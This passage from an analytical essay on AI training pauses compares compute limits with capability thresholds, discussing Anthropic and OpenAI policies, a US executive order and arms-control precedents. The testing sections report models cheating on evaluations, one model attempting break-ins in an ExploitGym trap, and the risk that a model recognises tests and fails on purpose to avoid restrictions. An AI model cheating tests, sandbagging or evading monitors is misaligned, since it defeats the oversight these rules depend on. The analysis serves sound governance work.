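| Planned activity | No pretraining of the next base model (Anthropic, November) | No reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment (OpenAI, August) | No training of the most capable models (OpenAI, September) |
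|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New pretraining run | Stops | Continues | Unclear |
| (b) Continued pretraining | Depends on wording | Continues | Stops |
| (c) Forty experiments | Continue as small-scale research | Continue | Continue |
| (d) Reinforcement learning | Continues | Stops | Stops |

Anthropic's wording clearly prohibits only the new pretraining run. The company could say that continued pretraining improves its present base model, not the next one. If it then sold the result under a new name, a rival could argue that this was the next base model. Replacing "pretraining of the next base model" with "any training on broad data, whatever parameters it starts from" would settle the question by prohibiting activity (b). The experiments are small next to a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, but together they use 2×10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic hasn't said how much compute counts as "small-scale".

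The September wording also leaves unclear whether the pause covers the new run. The new model starts with random parameters, which makes it one of the least capable models the company owns, and it may overtake the finished model only near the end of its training. The company therefore has to specify whether a pause on "the most capable models" covers a model that it expects to become one of them.

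A short pause on one stage may delay a developer's overall work very little, because the developer can change the order of its work. Continued pretraining, the experiments and reinforcement learning would together occupy the example developer's whole cluster for 29 days. If it had to delay the new pretraining run by six weeks, it could do all three first and would have only 13 days left to fill. The new model would arrive up to six weeks late, but the whole programme would finish just 13 days late. A two-week pause on reinforcement learning would cause even less delay, since the company could use the time for continued pretraining, which takes 15 days.

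Real developers have less freedom than this, because they can't always have data and staff ready for a different activity at short notice. Delaying the new model also matters in itself. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, a verifier learns little from seeing that a cluster stays busy during a pause, and a pause on one stage reduces the total amount of training only once the company runs out of other work.

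To confirm that no new pretraining took place, a verifier would need a list of every large run on the cluster and the parameters each one started from. Sensors that distinguish training from inference wouldn't be enough, since continued pretraining, the experiments and reinforcement learning are training too. The verifier would naturally start with the scheduling software that assigns chips to jobs, then examine the first checkpoint of any run that lasted more than a few days.

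### Waiting before a new model helps build the next one

Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The model may still do safety and security work during that time if Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, and to give human researchers time to study each new model first.

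He proposes a law that would make developers wait longer, 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would again be exempt. Diario TI notes that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 60 to competitive pressure, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

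Some outside evidence suggests that this kind of use matters. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. According to Tech Trenches' summary, ability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

During a wait, researchers can keep using the old model, so the company loses only the new model's advantage over it. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as unaided work and the new one makes it twice as fast. A 14-day wait would then set the company back by 1.4 days of work with the new model, and a 90-day wait by nine days. But if the old model made research twice as fast and the new one ten times as fast, a 14-day wait would set the company back by about 11 days. The rule therefore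 slows ordinary progress very little and has its largest effect after a sudden jump, which is the case that worries Amodei. These speeds are hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out whatever researchers learn about the new model while they wait.

### What a log of the waiting period would need

Tech Trenches objects that nobody has said who checks the 14 days, who logs which jobs used the new model, or whether anyone will publish the log. A useful log would need at least four kinds of entry:

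1. The time when training finished, with a fingerprint of the final parameters and of the last checkpoints before them. Otherwise researchers could use yesterday's checkpoint and say that the rule doesn't apply to it.
2. Every request to the model during the wait, with the account, the job and the number of tokens.
3. Where the answers went, especially any code added to the training software and any text added to the training data for a later model.
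4. Every use that the company classed as safety work, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

The log is useful only if it is complete. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has started to keep its most sensitive models on computing clusters with highly restricted access. If a new model's parameters exist nowhere else, one log at the entrance to those clusters could record every request. The verifier could then compare the logged tokens with the hours the chips ran.

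Power meters would be a poor substitute for such a log. If the example developer's new model has 1 trillion parameters, 1% of the cluster at 40% utilisation could generate about 240 billion tokens in 14 days. That would provide a great deal of research assistance, but to an outsider reading the meters it would look like a small increase in customer use.

Deciding which uses are exempt is harder than recording them. Anthropic is revising its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. If a new model helped with that during its 14 days, the work would count as safety research, but the next model would train on the results and might well become more capable. As with safety training during a freeze, inspectors would have to judge the work's purpose from the code and data.

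Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with employee-level access. They could read the log without publishing trade secrets, so they suit the task better than a foreign inspector. But the blogger thezvi doubts that the companies are giving evaluators that much access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches, so the public still has to rely on the evaluators' conclusions.

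Even a complete log wouldn't show when a wait should begin. The wait begins under Anthropic's rule when a model "advances the frontier", and under the proposed law when a model is much more capable than its predecessors. A verifier can tell whether either has happened only by testing what the model can do.

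## Pauses defined by what a model can do

A capability-based pause builds such tests into the rule itself. It forbids further training once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which the rule begins to apply. Whoever drafts one has to:

1. name a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers without human help;
2. choose tests that measure it;
3. set a pass mark;
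4. fix the points during training at which the developer must run the tests;
5. state what the developer must stop when a model reaches the mark, and what would allow it to resume.

The fifth step can take two forms. A ban on training any model that would have the ability applies before the run starts, so somebody has to forecast what the run will produce. A duty to stop training once the ability appears requires only a measurement, but by then the dangerous model already exists. Someone could steal its latest checkpoint, and as Barnett warned, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone.

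When a developer must stop training at a capability limit, the time between tests determines how far the model can exceed that limit. If the example developer tests every ten days, its cluster performs 3.4×10^25 FLOP between tests, more than the developer plans to use for all its reinforcement learning.

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is also hard to test. It can continue a text but barely follows instructions, and it performs worse than it would if engineers first brought down the learning rate, which is still high at that point. The developer would have to copy each checkpoint and give the copy some quick post-training before testing it. At 10^23 FLOP per copy, fourteen tests would occupy the whole cluster for about ten hours. But the company plans 300 times as much reinforcement learning for its finished model, and tests on the copies can't show what that additional training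 would add.

### What OpenAI's Critical level required

OpenAI already applies capability thresholds to itself. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards are required.

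A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In tests led by experts, Astra also escaped the protective sandbox of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

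This is impressive evidence, but the criterion refers to "many" systems, and the expert tests OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system. The company had to judge whether that was enough. A developer that wanted to keep training could have seen the same results and asked for tests on more targets.

Reaching Critical did not stop the training. OpenAI had held back a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra, but restarted it on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. By then it had isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded its monitoring and raised its standards for alignment. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, which most compute limits would allow. OpenAI also planned to release Astra soon, but to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit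 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the new safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

The burden of proof affects when a pause starts. A pause that began when a developer couldn't rule out the ability would have covered Astra in August, while one that required a positive finding would have started in September. OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High in hacking only in February, so its models went from one level to the next in about seven months, an interval that an annual test could have missed entirely.

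### Thresholds that the company can revise

Rules of this kind are often called if-then commitments, because the company commits to taking certain precautions if a model can do a certain thing. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends publishing them early and in rough form. Google DeepMind, for example, described its first framework as exploratory. Karnofsky argues that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should improve their commitments the way they improve products, by trying them out and fixing what doesn't work.

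That is a reasonable way to develop tests but a poor basis for a pause, because a company that can fix its commitment can also weaken it. For example, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This made the trigger depend partly on how good other companies' models were, which neither Anthropic nor an outside verifier can measure properly.

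Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no test result that would change his mind. The blogger thezvi says the essay does not explain how Amodei would realise he was wrong.

### The proposals of November 2026

Amodei also wants a public authority to have the power that his company's policy no longer provides. In Mynavi News's summary of his five principles for legislation, the last would let the authorities block training or deployment when a model reaches a certain capability level without safety and security standards to match. Another would let the government block any release, internal use or frontier training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

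Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls, given how immature risk assessment is. He would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. thezvi doesn't know how a law could require risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy for its real decisions.

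On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. At the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. They chose this focus because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

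This is a duty to stop based on a standard that changes. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Most of those details are missing. Business Standard points out that nobody has agreed on how to measure how much more capable than people an AI system may become. A model may be far better than any human at mathematics and worse than a child at some practical task, so a single limit "relative to people" would need a rule for combining abilities. It would also need a human reference group, because a limit based on the average adult would already restrict models in many subjects, while one based on the best specialists might not.

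Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control". To prevent such a system, rather than only punish its maker, a regulator would have to recognise it before training finished.

### A secret threshold in the United States

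The US government has ordered its own capability threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing AI models' advanced hacking abilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with other officials, so the test score alone doesn't settle it.

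Crossing the threshold has few consequences. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still developing is covered, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval for developing or releasing a model. If officials learned that a half-trained model was dangerously good at hacking, they would therefore have no power under the order to stop the training run.

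The threshold also covers only one kind of danger, hacking. The order treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model that could help someone build a biological weapon wouldn't be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to cheat, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But secrecy would be a serious obstacle in a pause. A company planning a training run couldn't work out for itself whether the resulting model would be covered, although the order allows officials to share assessments with developers. China would also have no reason to accept an American finding that an American model had stayed below a secret threshold.

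### One model, several scores

The same model can score very differently depending on the software around it, which testers call the harness. The harness gives the model its task and tools, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's methods for managing what the model remembers. If a pause had forbidden further training of any model that scored above 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra's training could continue.

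Scoring rules can matter even more. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider these figures robust. If a rule had set the limit at 40 hours, Sol would have been well below or well above it, depending on the scoring.

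A test can reasonably count cheating as either a failure or a success. A model that steals the answer to a programming test hasn't shown that it can program, so the attempt should count as a failure. In a hacking test, finding a way around the rules may be the ability that people are worried about. The parties to a pause must agree on how to score cheating before the first test, because afterwards each side will know which answer it prefers.

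Tests can also become less useful over time as their contents end up in training data. OpenAI worried that this contamination might explain Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, since the model could have been trained on the flaws or their solutions. It therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, a widely used program for running code in browsers. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

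Twenty tasks is a small number on which to base a legal limit. Suppose the pass mark is ten out of twenty and the tasks are independent. A model that can solve 60% of such tasks would score nine or fewer, and escape the pause, about 13% of the time. A model that can solve only 40% would score ten or more, and be stopped, 24% of the time. With 200 tasks and a pass mark of 100, both errors would fall below 0.3%.

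A developer could also improve its odds by running several equivalent versions of the test and submitting only the lowest score. With five versions of the twenty-task test, the 60% model would get below the mark about half the time.

### Weak elicitation and recognised tests

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Researchers call the second problem weak elicitation. It can come from poor instructions, missing tools, too little time, or training that teaches the model to refuse.

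An outside tester who counts refusals as failures could mistake better safety training for a lack of ability. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tester would give a model that could solve every hacking task a score of 8.5% if it refused at Astra's rate, and 41% if it refused at Sol's. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by reporting Astra's benchmark results with the wider access it gives security specialists, instead of the default version that customers use.

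Some models may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI built traps from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. A model could work on its assigned task or try to break into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted a break-in in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never did.

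OpenAI regards this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and it may well be right. But a model that recognised the traps would also produce a result of zero, and *Path to Astra* does not report how often Astra suspected a test. The experiment measured what a model chooses to do. In a test of what a model can do, recognising the test poses a different danger, because the model could fail on purpose and avoid the restrictions that follow a high score.

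Testers have some defences. They can compare results on obvious tests with results on tasks that look like ordinary work, and they can train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to keep an ability hidden. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, though this works less well if Altman and Brockman are right that more capable models are harder to monitor.

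### Forecasting an ability before the run

A ban on training models that would have an ability needs a forecast months in advance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests a common yardstick for such rules, and Altman and Brockman adopt it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers usually work with its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum over all N tokens of ln(p)

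Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) lists OpenAI's published perplexity values as roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so these must be logarithms. If they are natural logarithms per token, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and the newest models more than 45%. Under Pachocki's plan, the leading companies would agree not to go below a certain value until they could understand and monitor their models to a defined standard. He has not named the first value.

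Perplexity is attractive for defining a pause because developers can forecast it fairly well. Suppose the example developer's finished model is at 0.85 and a rule forbids anything below 0.80. The relation behind Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule implies that the new pretraining run would end at about 0.79. It would reach the limit after about 4.5×10^26 FLOP, nine tenths of the way through. A 1% forecasting error would move that point to between 4.2×10^26 and 4.8×10^26 FLOP. A regulator could therefore refuse the run in its planned form before it started.

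It is harder to predict what the model would be able to do at 0.80. OpenAI links the range below 0.8 to large gains in hacking and mathematics, but it learned this by training the models. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, remarks that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar point when it chose to limit FLOP.

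thezvi sees two further problems with perplexity, though he still considers it very useful. It only measures pretraining, and by OpenAI's graph GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have let most of that progress through.

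The other problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If a new method cut the same text into 10% fewer tokens, GPT-4's score would rise from 0.91 to 1.01 without any change in its predictions, a shift almost as large as the gap between 0.91 and 0.80. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but the companies would still need to agree on the text. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text it had kept out of training.

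Forecasts of specific dangerous abilities remain much weaker. In August, OpenAI had Astra available to test and could still say only that it might be Critical. Predicting that before training began would have been harder. Karnofsky thinks it may be impossible to get solid, quantified answers about some of these risks until models that clearly pose them exist. A ban based on forecasts therefore has to use a proxy such as perplexity, or set its limit far enough below the dangerous level to allow for forecasting errors.

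### The example developer under three capability rules

The table assumes that the finished model scores just below the pass mark on a hacking test, and that its log-perplexity is 0.85.

| Planned activity | Stop once the ability appears | No run expected to produce the ability | No base model below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New pretraining run | Starts, and stops at the first test above the mark | Probably forbidden, since the new model should be stronger | Forbidden as planned; allowed up to about 4.5×10^26 FLOP |
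| (b) Continued pretraining | Starts, and may stop early | Depends on the forecast | Allowed, ending at about 0.83 |
| (c) Forty experiments | Allowed | Allowed, if none starts from the finished model | Allowed |
| (d) Reinforcement learning | Starts, and may stop within days | Disputed, because forecasts are weakest here | Allowed, because it isn't measured |

Under a compute limit, the company would know these answers before it started. Under the first rule, it would learn the answer for activity (a) only after spending perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, which would give it a strong financial interest in a low score. The rules differ most on reinforcement learning. If the company trained the model on hacking tasks, the model's hacking ability could pass the threshold with very little compute, but the perplexity limit would allow the whole activity.

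### What the verifier needs

The verifier first needs access to checkpoints. It has to test the same parameters that the company is training, so it should calculate each checkpoint's fingerprint where the company stores the checkpoint. It also needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous tasks, and permission to train a copy. Access to the released product isn't enough, because an unreleased model may be stronger and the released one may refuse.

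Both sides must also trust the tests. The tasks have to stay secret until the developer has handed over the checkpoint, and there must be enough of them that luck rarely decides the result. This is very difficult between rival states. American testers would be reluctant to show a Chinese company tasks built on unknown security flaws, and the Chinese company wouldn't want to send its model abroad. A neutral site, or the Confidential Computing described earlier, might allow the test to be run on the model without either side copying the other's secrets. The test records would still need protection. When Astra used two unknown flaws during its evaluation, anyone who could read the record could have learned how to use them.

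Third, the verifier needs a say in how the tests are run. It should agree in advance with the developer on the harness, the tools, the time and tokens allowed for each attempt, the number of attempts, and the treatment of cheating and refusals. The developer should also record every run of the official tests, so that it can't submit only the lowest score. Someone also has to contain the model during testing, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a hacking evaluation.

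A verifier can test only the models it knows about. A developer could submit a weak model for every scheduled test and train a stronger one elsewhere, so the verifier would still need a record of every large training run.

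## Fixed input limits compared with capability standards

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule because the legislature decides in advance what is forbidden, while a ban on dangerous driving is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counted as dangerous in each case.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that a rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to set the right limit in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to guess what it requires before they act and a court has to decide later. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law intends if they can easily find out how it applies to something they are planning.

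If a court decides only after training that a model was too dangerous to create, the pause has already failed. This is a reason to prefer a detailed rule to a standard for AI, even though few companies will ever plan a run near 10^26 FLOP and a detailed rule is most worth the effort of writing when it settles many cases.

Kaplow treats the date at which a law gets its content as a separate question from how detailed the law is. What the law measures is separate too, so a limit on capability doesn't have to be a standard:

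| What the law limits | Content fixed in advance | Content decided later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | No run above 10^26 FLOP | No run of "frontier scale" |
| Capability | No further training once a model solves ten of twenty named hacking tasks | No further training of a model with dangerous hacking ability |

People usually compare the top left of this table with the bottom right, which confuses disagreement about what to measure with disagreement about how much to leave to judgement. OpenAI's "Critical" level belongs at the bottom right because the company had to decide for itself how many successful attacks were enough.

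### Why MIRI chose FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rather limit capabilities, but developers can only measure those after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. It also points out that a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before starting, and so is unlikely to exceed a compute limit by accident. An honest company could exceed a capability limit between tests without knowing.

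A FLOP limit also gives inspectors less to argue about, which matters in a treaty where American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run. But someone still has to decide how to count synthetic data and teacher models.

The institute concedes that FLOP tracks capability only roughly, since better data and algorithms can make a smaller run produce the stronger model. Its treaty would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, and inspectors would approve only methods that existed before the treaty took effect. If methods and data stayed nearly constant, differences in capability would depend more on compute. These restrictions make the FLOP limit easier to defend, but officials would have to decide what counts as a new method, which brings back some of the discretion the limit was supposed to remove.

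### Hooker's critique and the "first filter" defence

The best-known case against compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. She calls the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and points out that neither the EU nor the US justified its number. She argues that researchers can't justify one either, because they are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Their formulas predict how well a model will continue a text, and are often based on fewer than 100 models. Models' ability to write code has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other abilities have improved erratically.

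Hooker accepts fixed limits for stable quantities, such as the alcohol in a driver's blood. She argues that the relation between compute and performance changes too quickly for a fixed limit, and that small models now often beat much larger ones. In one of her examples, Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, with only 4.5% as many.

That example is weaker than it looks, because it compares parameter counts instead of training compute. BLOOM's developers trained it on about 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9×10^23 FLOP. A model with 8 billion parameters reaches the same total after about 8 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama-3 8B, another of the small models Hooker mentions, on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2×10^23 FLOP, more than BLOOM used.

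Hooker's comparison of Llama-3 8B with Falcon 180B holds up better. Falcon has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Llama-3 8B. Yet Hooker reports that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms it. Neither model is dangerous, but the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden Falcon and allowed the better model.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that changes as models do. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked by an index of several measures. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of the median income and moves as incomes change. This is a sensible way to plan audits, because regulators would know roughly how many models to expect. It would fail as the definition of a pause, because some models are always in the top 10%, even if all models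 are harmless. A developer also couldn't tell before training whether its model would be in that group, because that depends on what its rivals build.

Heim and Koessler replied in *Training Compute Thresholds* that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds. They agree with her that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring new abilities, and new abilities tend to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose. Regulators can still use a crude measure as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then use tests to determine what the developer has to do. Similarly, under EU law, a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates, but nobody assumes that it is harmful.

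Heim and Koessler's argument doesn't support a compute cap that works as a ban. They want crude measures such as compute to trigger light duties that regulators can lift, and they say stricter requirements should generally come with higher thresholds. The draft treaty attaches the strictest possible requirement, a ban, to a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered it very cautious to apply even oversight and testing to models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

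The two sides weigh mistakes differently. Heim and Koessler worry about burdening companies whose models turn out to be harmless. The institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, and says the driver should brake. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is hard to justify unless one accepts that comparison and will tolerate the limit even if it wrongly forbids many runs.

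Later work has mostly strengthened Hooker's case. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but they didn't expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold may match those above it if it uses more compute on each answer. Counting that extra compute would make a model's legal status depend on how people use it. The effect has limits, since a model at GPT-4's level may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more compute per answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's criticism and lists distillation and cheap fine-tuning as further ways around a threshold. These workarounds are a problem even when the threshold is only a first filter, because nobody will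 test the models it misses.

### A lawyer's case for exact capability limits

The 2024 forum post *What could a policy banning AGI look like* considers a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It asks whether a vague definition would be a problem, given that many laws contain them. A lawyer replied in 2025 with *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*.

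The lawyer objects most strongly to bans on any AI that could cause human extinction, because nobody can prove a breach of such a ban until the harm has happened. Vague definitions work in criminal law because society survives a wrong verdict, and because the threat of prison discourages people from testing the boundary. An AGI ban would more likely resemble the EU's AI Act, which fines companies. Companies could treat the fines as a business expense and stay just inside the wording, as multinationals do with tax law.

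The lawyer therefore wants exact thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help or to deceive people systematically. The lawyer fears that policymakers left to themselves will choose compute caps, which companies will find ways around. The proposed thresholds are modeled on those used in nuclear arms control: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km.

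The argument about timing is convincing, but the nuclear examples support compute caps better than they support capability thresholds. Inspectors can measure kilograms and kilometres without predicting what anyone will do with the material, but there is no unit for measuring "systematic deception". The examples also aren't all bans, since nuclear inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement. The lawyer offers the AI abilities only as illustrations, so the hardest part of the drafting still has to be done.

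In practice, a law that defines capabilities vaguely might still come to rely on a compute figure. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a compute threshold could clarify policies about "systems with dangerous capabilities", and that courts might use training compute as a sign of risk even if a law doesn't mention it.

An exact capability limit can also stop the wrong model. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose a pause stops the training of any model that correctly answers 90% of a set of expert biology questions. A good tutoring model could reach that score without being able to guide a beginner through the laboratory work needed to make a weapon, and its developer would still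 have to stop training it. Righetti proposes more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with the model's help. Such a trial takes time, so the rule would have to specify whether training may continue until the results arrive.

### Two limits from arms control

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 shows that an exact limit doesn't guarantee an exact measurement. Outsiders estimated the yield of an underground nuclear test from its seismic waves. American formulas relied heavily on tests in Nevada, but the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries these waves better, so the formulas could overestimate the yield of Soviet tests there. If seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, an uncorrected magnitude difference of 0.3 between the sites makes a 150-kiloton test look like one of almost 380 kilotons.

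In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists believed the Soviet tests complied. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's site with instruments placed close to the bomb. A 1990 protocol allowed such measurements for planned tests above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after the two leaders signed it.

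The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both individual battleships and whole fleets, much like a per-run cap combined with a developer-wide one. A new battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons, and Britain and the United States could each keep a total of 525,000 tons of battleships. When updating an existing battleship, a navy could add up to 3,000 tons, but only to protect it against aircraft and submarines.

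The treaty restrained the construction of battleships, but competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could build. Navies built cruisers up to that size, and some Italian ones exceeded it by more than 1,000 tons. Governments had to declare the displacement of their new ships, but the treaty provided for no inspections. A pause that limits only pretraining would encourage a similar shift towards reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

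Both comparisons are of limited use. The yield of a bomb is a large part of what makes it dangerous, while FLOP are an input that developers keep learning to use more efficiently. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure of a ship's strength, but a battleship took years to build and was in view of other countries for much of its service. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that the country testing the bomb can't suppress, but training produces no such signal, and a developer can copy the trained model in minutes.

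*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares compute with uranium, which is a closer match because it is also an input. Unlike a stock of uranium, though, a finished calculation leaves nothing that inspectors can weigh years later.

A small breach could also matter more under an AI pause than under the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches of that limit each year, since a 160-kiloton test would have changed little between two countries that already had thousands of warheads. If an AI pause is meant to prevent a single uncontrollable model, one breach could defeat that purpose.

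### Letting compute select and tests decide

A two-step design uses a compute threshold to choose which models to examine and a capability test to decide which of them must stop. Heim and Koessler read the EU's AI Act this way, because a company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that goes further. For each model above a compute threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model, its security and the company's management, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

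Filtering models by compute before testing them prevents many false alarms. Suppose developers plan 1,000 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Testing every model would catch nine dangerous models and stop about 50 harmless ones. If a compute filter first removes 900 models, including one of the dangerous ten, the test catches about eight dangerous models and stops only about five harmless ones. The filter therefore misses nearly one more dangerous model than testing everything would. To reduce such misses, its threshold should be much lower than the level at which anyone expects danger. A low threshold is also easier to accept when it triggers a test rather than a ban, because an unnecessary test is far less burdensome.

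Compute can also determine when tests take place. If the example developer had to test after every 5×10^25 FLOP, its new pretraining run would include ten tests, about two weeks apart. The developer couldn't postpone a test by training more slowly or fit in more training between tests by adding chips.

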